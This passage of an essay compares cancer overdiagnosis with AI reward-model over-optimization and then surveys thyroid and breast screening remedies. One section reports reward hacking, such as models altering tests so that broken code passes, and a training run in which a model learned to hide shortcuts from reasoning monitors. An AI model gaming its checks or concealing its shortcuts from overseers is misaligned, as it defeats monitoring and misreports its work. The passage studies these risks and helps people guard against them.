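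One of their methods was to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. A larger *n* means more optimization. If *d* measures how far this selection moves the chatbot's answers from its original ones, the gold score closely followed

*d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back where it started at twice that distance. (Strictly, *d* is the square root of a statistical distance called the KL divergence.) Larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more judgments, allowed more optimization before quality fell.

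This curve has the same shape as net benefit in the screening model, but it declines for a different reason. In screening, the proxy keeps counting the same two kinds of cancer, in worsening proportions. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, optimization finds unusual answers that the proxy overrates, including kinds that were rare or absent in the proxy's training data.

One remedy is to collect new judgments on the chatbot's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Over-optimization became less severe with each round of retraining, as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. The Danish comparison of two screening models also suggested that better labels help. However, each round improved the answers by less than the one before, and if a round began with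 a chatbot that was already over-optimized, later rounds often failed to repair it.

### Shortcuts that disappear from view

Google reported a different kind of failure in October 2026. Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for reward hacking, or scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task. A model asked to fix a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model. That work included an analysis of a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

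Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61% during training. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to the full safety report, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones fallen from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by its wording would have seen a large improvement, even though its behavior got somewhat worse.

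Suppose a successful solution earns a reward of 1, a shortcut always succeeds, and mentioning the shortcut incurs a penalty *c*. The shortcut then earns 1 − *c* if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. Honest work earns *q* on average, where *q* is the chance that it succeeds. On any task hard enough for *q* to be below 1, the unmentioned shortcut earns the most, so training favors it, and a larger penalty doesn't change this.

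Google analyzed one small run that didn't produce any released model. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change in the first run. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found much the same in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), where they penalized the reasoning on purpose. Google cites its result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes while reasoning.

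### Where the comparison breaks down

Training changes an AI model in whatever direction raises its score, but a tumor doesn't change in response to how doctors measure it. Paying a clinic to find cancers doesn't make indolent tumors look more dangerous or progressive ones harder to detect. The Google result therefore has no real counterpart in screening. The closest thing would be a change in a doctor's behavior, such as no longer recording something because of a penalty.

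This difference also affects how far each can go wrong. A screening program can't find more indolent cancers than the reservoir contains, although the thyroid reservoir is large enough to allow a lot of overdiagnosis. An AI model can produce a practically unlimited variety of answers, so further optimization can keep finding new ones that the reward model scores incorrectly.

People and institutions can also limit the effects of a screening measure. Doctors decide whether to operate, patients can decline a test, and governments can change what they pay for. These checks worked quickly for thyroid surgery in South Korea and slowly for Medicare's payments for computer-aided detection. A training run makes many thousands of small adjustments that nobody reviews individually, but a single developer can stop it at once.

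AI developers can also often measure the outcome sooner than screening researchers can. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could check the gold score throughout training and see where it peaked. Screening researchers may wait 20 years for a comparable answer, because quicker measures such as MASAI's interval cancers leave it uncertain. A developer who finds a problem can go back to an earlier version of the model or repeat the run with a different reward, but the removal of a patient's thyroid is irreversible.

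Developers can see within minutes whether a program works, but they cannot quickly check whether a chatbot's advice leaves people better off a year later or how a model will behave in untested situations. Medicine has one advantage over AI development here, because cancer deaths are eventually recorded whether or not anyone was optimizing to reduce them.

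## Ways to reduce overdiagnosis from human and AI screening

An indolent cancer harms a patient only through a series of decisions: to search for it, biopsy it, call it cancer, and remove it. Doctors can stop before any of these steps. Stopping earlier spares the patient more, but doctors then know less about the tumor, so every remedy risks missing some progressive cancers.

### Searching less

In 2017 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on screening, recommended against screening adults without symptoms for thyroid cancer. The best evidence for this advice is South Korea's decline in thyroid screening, which suggests that less scanning misses few dangerous cancers, though some deaths could still come later. The recommendation doesn't stop clinics from selling scans, and it doesn't cover nodules that doctors notice on scans they ordered for another reason.

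Ending breast screening altogether would lead to more deaths, but programs can stop at an age when overdiagnosis becomes common. According to the national guidelines listed in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Britain stops inviting women at 71, though older women can still ask for a mammogram, and Canada's 2024 draft suggests no screening from 75. Richman and colleagues' estimates of overdiagnosis at ages 75 to 84 ranged from 36% to 47%, so an age limit should prevent a good deal of it. But some healthy older women will live long enough to die of a cancer that a mammogram would have caught.

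### Risk-based breast screening

Another approach is to screen women according to their individual risk of breast cancer. WISDOM (Women Informed to Screen Depending on Measures of Risk) tested this in a randomized trial of 28,372 American women aged 40 to 74. Researchers told half of the women to have a mammogram every year. For the other half, they estimated each woman's risk from nine genes, from a score that combines many small genetic differences, and from a standard model that includes breast density and family history, then gave her one of four screening recommendations.

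| Risk group | Share of women | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest: 5-year risk of at least 6%, or a high-risk gene variant | 2% | Mammogram and MRI, alternating every 6 months |
| Elevated: top 2.5% for their age | 8% | Mammogram every year |
| Average | 63% | Mammogram every 2 years from age 50 |
| Lowest: in their 40s with a 5-year risk below 1.3% | 27% | No screening until 50 or until risk rises |

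*Risk-Based Mammography* (Ebell, 2026) points out that almost nine in ten women in the trial's risk-based group were supposed to have a mammogram every two years from age 50. For most women, the trial therefore compared that schedule with annual screening from 40.

Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues, in *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, reported the results in December 2025, after a median follow-up of 5.1 years.

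| Outcome | Risk-based | Annual | Ratio of rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers at stage IIB or higher | 21 | 31 | 0.62 (0.35–1.12) |
| All cancers, including DCIS | 260 | 263 | 1.03 (0.87–1.23) |
| DCIS | 56 | 59 | 0.98 (0.68–1.42) |
| Biopsies | 1,029 | 943 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) |
| Mammograms | 32,332 | 34,751 | 0.92 (0.90–0.93) |

The trial mainly tested whether risk-based screening would lead to more cancers at stage IIB or higher, which have a much worse outlook. The researchers had decided to accept up to 50 extra cases per 100,000 women per year. This limit was lenient, since the rate in the group screened annually turned out to be 48, so the limit allowed the rate to roughly double. However, the confidence interval excludes an increase of more than about 4 per 100,000. Risk-based screening did not reduce biopsies, which was the trial's other main aim.

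According to OncoBriefs' *Screening for Breast Cancer* (2026), three epidemiologists, Frerik Smit, Jay Kaufman and Arnaud Chiolero, questioned in an April 2026 letter to *JAMA* whether matching screening to risk reduces overdiagnosis, since mammograms will still find slow-growing tumors. The trial's results give them some support. Both groups had almost the same number of cancers and of DCIS cases, whereas a schedule that reduced overdiagnosis should have produced fewer. There is also reason to expect this result, because risk models generally predict whether a woman will be diagnosed with breast cancer, including indolent cancer. The WISDOM researchers replied that a single schedule for everyone is "increasingly anachronistic" and that sorting women by risk can both improve detection and reduce harm. That may be true of a future program, but this trial didn't show the reduction in harm.

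The trial was a weak test of the idea, though, because many women didn't follow their assigned schedule. The annual group had 0.47 recorded mammograms per woman per year, or about one every two years, and the risk-based group had 0.43. Esserman and colleagues found that women told to have fewer mammograms often had extra ones. Two groups screened almost equally often should have similar numbers of cancers of every kind, so the trial can't show whether following the risk-based advice would reduce overdiagnosis or be safe.

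The Society of Breast Imaging, which recommends annual mammograms from age 40, criticized the trial from the opposite side. Yee, in *SBI*, reports the society's objections that the trial enrolled far fewer women than the 65,000 planned, that participants reported their own cancers and biopsies, and that many did not follow their assigned schedule. These objections are fair, but the society was wrong to say that the trial recorded only cancers at stage IIB or higher. The trial counted 523 cancers of all stages.

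Less screening could harm the lowest-risk women most. Their risk was only relatively low, at 169 invasive cancers per 100,000 women per year, compared with 233 in the average group. Nobody in the highest-risk group had a cancer at stage IIB or higher, which is encouraging but could be luck. The group had only 291 women and probably about 20 invasive cancers. If the proportions had matched the annual group's, about three of those cancers would have been stage IIB or higher. A similar European trial, MyPeBS, is due to report in 2027.

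### Raising the threshold for a biopsy

Doctors can still decide not to biopsy something a scan has found. The American Thyroid Association's 2015 guideline generally advised against biopsying nodules smaller than 1 cm, even suspicious ones, unless there were signs of spread. In South Korea in 2008, tumors under 1 cm accounted for about three-fifths of thyroid cancer diagnoses, so a strict 1 cm limit would have prevented or postponed most diagnoses. Doctors don't apply such limits consistently. *Active surveillance or surgical resection?* (Qin, Chang et al., 2026) surveyed 36 medical institutions in southern China. Six recommended biopsy for every suspicious nodule, and nine recommended it only for those above a certain size.

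A small nodule could turn out to be one of the few that spread. Doctors can reduce this risk by repeating the ultrasound and taking a biopsy if the nodule grows.

A higher threshold for biopsy is harder to justify in breast screening. Radiologists rate breast abnormalities on the BI-RADS scale, where category 4A means a 2% to 10% chance of cancer. The review of breast screening guidelines describes a hospital where 1,083 of 2,433 biopsied abnormalities were in this category, and about 8.8% of those 1,083 were cancer. If doctors had watched the 1,083 instead, they would have avoided about 990 biopsies of harmless tissue and delayed the diagnosis of about 95 cancers. Some of the 95 were presumably indolent, but doctors can't tell how many because they have no long record of watching small invasive breast cancers.

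### Fewer biopsies of harmless nodules

AI can also help decide which nodules to biopsy. In *Optimizing Thyroid Nodule Management With Artificial Intelligence*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial system on old ultrasound images of 4,572 nodules from two Chinese hospitals. Radiologists had judged all of them suspicious and sent them for biopsy. The researchers worked out which biopsies doctors would have skipped if they had followed the AI.

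| | Biopsied in practice | Biopsied if doctors followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Benign nodules | 3,134 | 415 |
| Cancers | 1,438 | 1,315 |
| Total | 4,572 | 1,730 |

The AI would have spared 87% of the patients with benign nodules a needle biopsy, but it would still have sent 91% of the cancers for biopsy. The biopsies it avoids are mostly the result of false positives, although Ni and colleagues present avoiding them as a possible "safeguard against overdiagnosis".

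Suppose 90% of these cancers were overdiagnosed, the share that Vaccarella and colleagues estimated for Korean women, and that the AI missed indolent and progressive cancers equally often. The number of overdiagnosed patients would fall by 9%, from about 1,294 to 1,184, and about 12 of the 123 missed cancers would be progressive. The AI would reduce overdiagnosis only by missing cancers, so a more accurate version would reduce it less. A size limit, by contrast, leaves undiagnosed the small cancers that are most likely to be indolent, although it doesn't help separate benign nodules from cancers.

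Avoiding benign biopsies is still worthwhile. In American breast screening, false positives cost about $2.8 billion a year and overdiagnosis about $1.2 billion, according to an estimate in the same review of screening guidelines. But the thyroid result needs a test in real patients. Eighteen of the cancers that the AI classified as benign had looked highly suspicious to radiologists, and Ni and colleagues recommend continued monitoring of every nodule the AI classifies as benign. The AI also outperformed 21 radiologists in a separate comparison, but they were at a disadvantage because the test used only nodules that radiologists had already judged suspicious.

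### Watching small thyroid cancers

Active surveillance can prevent most of the physical harm from overdiagnosis, but it can't prevent overdiagnosis itself because it begins after the diagnosis. Akira Miyauchi proposed it for small thyroid tumors at Kuma Hospital in Kobe, Japan, in 1993. *Early Diagnosis of Low-Risk Papillary Thyroid Cancer Results Rather in Overtreatment* traces his reasoning to autopsy studies and to a screening exercise that found thyroid cancer in 3.5% of otherwise healthy Japanese women. Far fewer would ever become ill from it, so he thought doctors could watch these tumors and operate only on those that progressed.

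*Long-Term Outcomes of Active Surveillance and Immediate Surgery for Adult Patients* (Miyauchi, Ito and colleagues, 2023) covers 5,646 patients with papillary cancers of about 1 cm or less and no sign of spread. 3,222 chose surveillance, with an ultrasound once or twice a year, and 2,424 had surgery within a year. Doctors recommended surgery to the surveillance patients if the tumor grew by at least 3 mm or cancer appeared in a lymph node.

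| | Surveillance | Immediate surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Median follow-up | 7.3 years | 11.9 years |
| Tumor grew by 3 mm or more within 10 years | 4.7% | – |
| New cancer in lymph nodes within 10 years | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Had at least one operation | 12% | 100% |
| Deaths from thyroid cancer | 0 | 0 |

For every 1,000 patients, surveillance meant about 890 fewer operations and about 7 more people with cancer in their lymph nodes within ten years. Surgeons could usually remove those nodes. One patient in each group developed cancer in the lungs, and both were alive more than 18 years after diagnosis.

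The patients were not randomly assigned. Those who had surgery were younger and had slightly larger tumors, so they may have been at higher risk from the start. A quarter of the surveillance group had dropped out of follow-up by the end of 2022, many during the COVID-19 pandemic. Deaths from papillary cancer can come decades after diagnosis, so the absence of deaths is not conclusive. Still, nodal spread was rare even after 20 years (1.7%), which would be surprising if many of these tumors were dangerous.

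Surveillance isn't suitable for every small tumor. *Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma in the Era of De-Escalation* advises against it for tumors close to the windpipe or the nerve that moves the vocal cords, where slight growth could do serious damage. Some patients also find surveillance hard to live with. *Long-Term Durability of Active Surveillance of Small, Low-Risk Papillary Thyroid Cancer* followed 200 patients outside Japan, 155 of whom chose surveillance. None died of thyroid cancer or developed distant spread over about six years. But Targeted Oncology's *Active Surveillance a Safe Viable Option in Papillary Thyroid Cancer* reports that only 58.5% of those under 45 were still on surveillance after five years, compared with 94.9% of those aged 65 and over. Younger patients often switched to treatment because they preferred it, not because their cancer had progressed.

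### Monitoring DCIS

The COMET trial tested a similar approach for low-risk DCIS. It randomly assigned 957 American women to usual care, which normally means surgery, or to active monitoring. *The COMET Trial*, by the National Breast Cancer Coalition, reports that after two years, 5.9% of the usual-care group and 4.2% of the monitoring group had been diagnosed with invasive breast cancer.

Monitoring didn't prevent invasive cancer. Surgeons remove the whole area, and pathologists sometimes find a small invasive cancer in it that the biopsy missed. In a monitored woman, the same cancer goes undetected until it is large enough to show on a mammogram. Only a little over half of the women assigned to usual care had surgery, which also makes any difference between the two groups harder to detect.

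The Dutch LORD trial shows the problem of hidden invasive cancer more clearly. The ASCO Post's *Early Results From a Trial of Active Surveillance for Low-Risk DCIS* reports on 1,423 women followed for about two years, nearly all of whom chose their own treatment. Of the 363 women who had surgery, 33 had invasive cancer, and pathologists found 29 of these cancers in the tissue removed during the operation. Doctors have diagnosed 63 invasive cancers among the 1,060 women on surveillance.

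If hidden invasive cancer was equally common in both groups, about 85 of the women on surveillance had it at the start, and at least 20 of them would still have an undiscovered invasive cancer. Surgery would have led to overdiagnosis of any that are tiny and indolent, but treatment is being delayed for any that are progressive. The invasive tumors found during surveillance averaged 9 mm, compared with 6 mm in the surgery group, but were not more aggressive. Two years is too short to know how many of the cancers will cause harm.

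These trials also cover only some of the diagnoses that AI adds to breast screening. LORD enrolled only patients with grade 1 or 2 DCIS, but more than half of the extra DCIS found with AI in the MASAI trial was high-grade. The trials don't apply to the extra invasive cancers that AI finds either.

### Renaming low-risk lesions

Some doctors would rather not call low-risk lesions cancer. The best-known example is a thyroid tumor that sits inside a capsule and doesn't invade it. Pathologists used to classify it as a type of papillary cancer. In 2016 an international group led by the pathologist Yuri Nikiforov renamed it noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features, or NIFTP. The group had reviewed 109 patients with such tumors, and none had a recurrence or died of the disease during 10 to 26 years of follow-up. Among 101 patients whose otherwise similar tumors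 had invaded the capsule or blood vessels, 12 had a recurrence or other adverse outcome.

Renaming the tumor has a limited benefit because a pathologist can diagnose NIFTP only by examining the whole capsule after an operation. The new name mainly spares the patient further surgery, radioactive iodine and the belief that she has cancer. Critics note that pathologists don't always agree on which tumors qualify. Nikiforov's group tightened the definition in 2018 after other hospitals reported a few cases that had spread to lymph nodes.

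The name used for DCIS affects whether women want surgery. In a 2013 study, Zehra Omer and colleagues described DCIS to 394 healthy women using different terms. When they called it "noninvasive cancer", 47% of the women preferred surgery, compared with 31% when they called it "abnormal cells". The main objection to renaming DCIS is that a milder name could falsely reassure patients. In the LORD trial, 8% of the women who had surgery already had invasive cancer, and a woman who thinks she has only abnormal cells may skip the mammograms that would find it.

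Renaming a lesion so that it no longer counts as cancer lowers official incidence as soon as pathologists adopt the new name, even if doctors operate on just as many people. An AI model trained on older diagnoses will keep scoring the lesion as cancer until its developers retrain it with corrected labels.

### Training AI on disagreement

The Lown Institute's *How AI-powered cancer screening could impact overuse* describes a proposal by Adamson and Welch to train AI to identify slides on which pathologists disagree. Several pathologists would read each slide, and the model would learn three labels: cancer, not cancer, and disputed.

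A model with three labels (cancer, not cancer and disputed) gives doctors information that an ordinary score doesn't. For example, one kind of lesion might split every panel of pathologists evenly. With another kind, pathologists might all agree on which lesions are cancer, and half are, but a model can't tell which. A model trained on one pathologist's diagnosis per lesion would give both kinds a score of 0.5. A three-label model would label the first kind disputed and give the second a 50% chance of being cancer and no chance of being disputed. More careful examination could show which lesions of the second kind are cancer, but for the first kind, the definition of cancer is itself in doubt.

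The approach suits melanoma, where pathologists often disagree. A doctor could remove a disputed mole completely and monitor the patient without diagnosing cancer. But some disputed lesions are dangerous. Many early invasive melanomas would probably be disputed, and some patients might get too little follow-up.

Disagreement is also only a proxy for harmlessness. Everyone on a panel can agree that a 5 mm thyroid tumor is papillary cancer, even though nearly all such tumors are harmless. For thyroid cancer, the model would have to predict whether the tumor will cause harm.

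### Training AI on progression

Active surveillance could supply the labels needed to train AI to predict tumor progression, because doctors leave the tumors in place and measure them repeatedly. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, argues that AI for patients under surveillance should estimate progression over time instead of repeating the original diagnosis. It describes a study of 699 patients in which 68 tumors progressed over a median of about three and a half years. Diffuse thyroid disease and blood vessels inside the tumor were associated with progression. The study used conventional statistics, and 68 cases is very few for training an image model.

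The labels used to train a model also need care. Hospitals record operations reliably, but surgery often doesn't mean that the cancer progressed. Of the 394 surveillance patients in Kobe who later had surgery, only 94 had it because of progression. Another 163 had it because the doctor preferred it, 58 because they preferred it themselves, and 79 because of another condition or some other reason. A model trained on surgery would mostly learn to predict who gets operated on rather than whose cancer progresses. Growth can also be a misleading label, since small differences between ultrasound measurements can look like rapid growth.

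A model trained only on surveillance patients would have little data on the tumors that doctors considered too risky to watch. If a clinic used it on such tumors, it could give a progressive cancer a reassuring score. The Lown Institute also mentions that Australian researchers suggested training AI on autopsy studies, which include many cancers that did not cause death. But most of the people autopsied would have had no recent scan of the tumor, so autopsies may be more useful for models that analyze tissue than for those that analyze scans.

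In breast screening, some models predict a woman's future risk from a normal mammogram, and a few seem to predict dangerous cancers better than cancer overall. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* (Pesapane, Nicosia and colleagues, 2025) reviews one British model with an AUC of 0.68 for any cancer within three years and 0.72 for cancers at stage II or higher. Another model rated 6% of women as high-risk, and that group had roughly 30% of the stage II or higher cancers over the next two years. This could help direct MRI scans to women who need them, but it would be a poor basis for reducing everyone else's screening, because roughly 70% of those cancers occurred in women not rated as high-risk.

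The Danish comparison of labels suggests that even a modest change in what a model is trained to predict can affect how much overdiagnosis results. No trial has yet shown that an AI trained on progression or death reduces unnecessary treatment without increasing the number of dangerous cancers missed.

### What a deployed AI tool should report

Health services are already using AI trained on ordinary diagnoses, so they need to watch for overdiagnosis as it happens. The following measures together could reveal it.

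| Measure, per 1,000 people screened | What it helps to show | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers by grade and subtype | Whether the extra cancers are mostly slow-growing | Within months |
| Cancers between screens and at later rounds | Whether the tool found cancers early or only found more | 2–6 years |
| Stage III and IV cancers | Whether fewer cancers reach a dangerous stage | Several years |
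| Operations, radiation and chemotherapy | What patients went through | From the first year |
| Deaths from the cancer | Whether screening with the tool saves more lives | 10 years or more |

Treatment figures deserve more attention because they can help show whether AI screening is adding to overdiagnosis. If AI finds progressive cancers earlier, the total number of breast operations over several years should stay about the same, while mastectomies and chemotherapy should become less common. If it mostly finds indolent cancers, operations will increase without a decline in mastectomies or chemotherapy. Treatment also changes for other reasons, so a program needs a comparison group, such as regions that adopt the tool later.

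Pesapane and colleagues recommend tracking interval cancers by subtype and breast density wherever programs use AI to screen some women less often. They also want limits on how much programs can lengthen the time between screens, and rules set in advance for stopping if interval cancers increase among women rated low-risk. These measures are the most direct protection against missing progressive cancers.

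A single clinic screens too few women to reliably detect a change in its rate of interval cancers. At the rate in MASAI's control group, a clinic that screened 10,000 women would expect about 18 interval cancers over two years. Chance alone could easily shift that number by 8 in either direction, so the clinic could miss an increase of almost half. A national program that screened a million women would expect about 1,760 and could detect a change of roughly 5%. Clinics therefore need to pool their results, including those for each cancer subtype, where the numbers are even smaller.

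A stopping rule based only on interval cancers would not limit overdiagnosis, because software that flags more cancers of every kind would easily pass it. Programs also need a rule for when low-grade cancers and operations increase for several years but late-stage cancers don't fall. They could then raise the score at which the software flags a mammogram. This would reduce recalls and probably overdiagnoses, but the software would also miss some progressive cancers, so programs would have to keep counting interval and late-stage cancers afterward.
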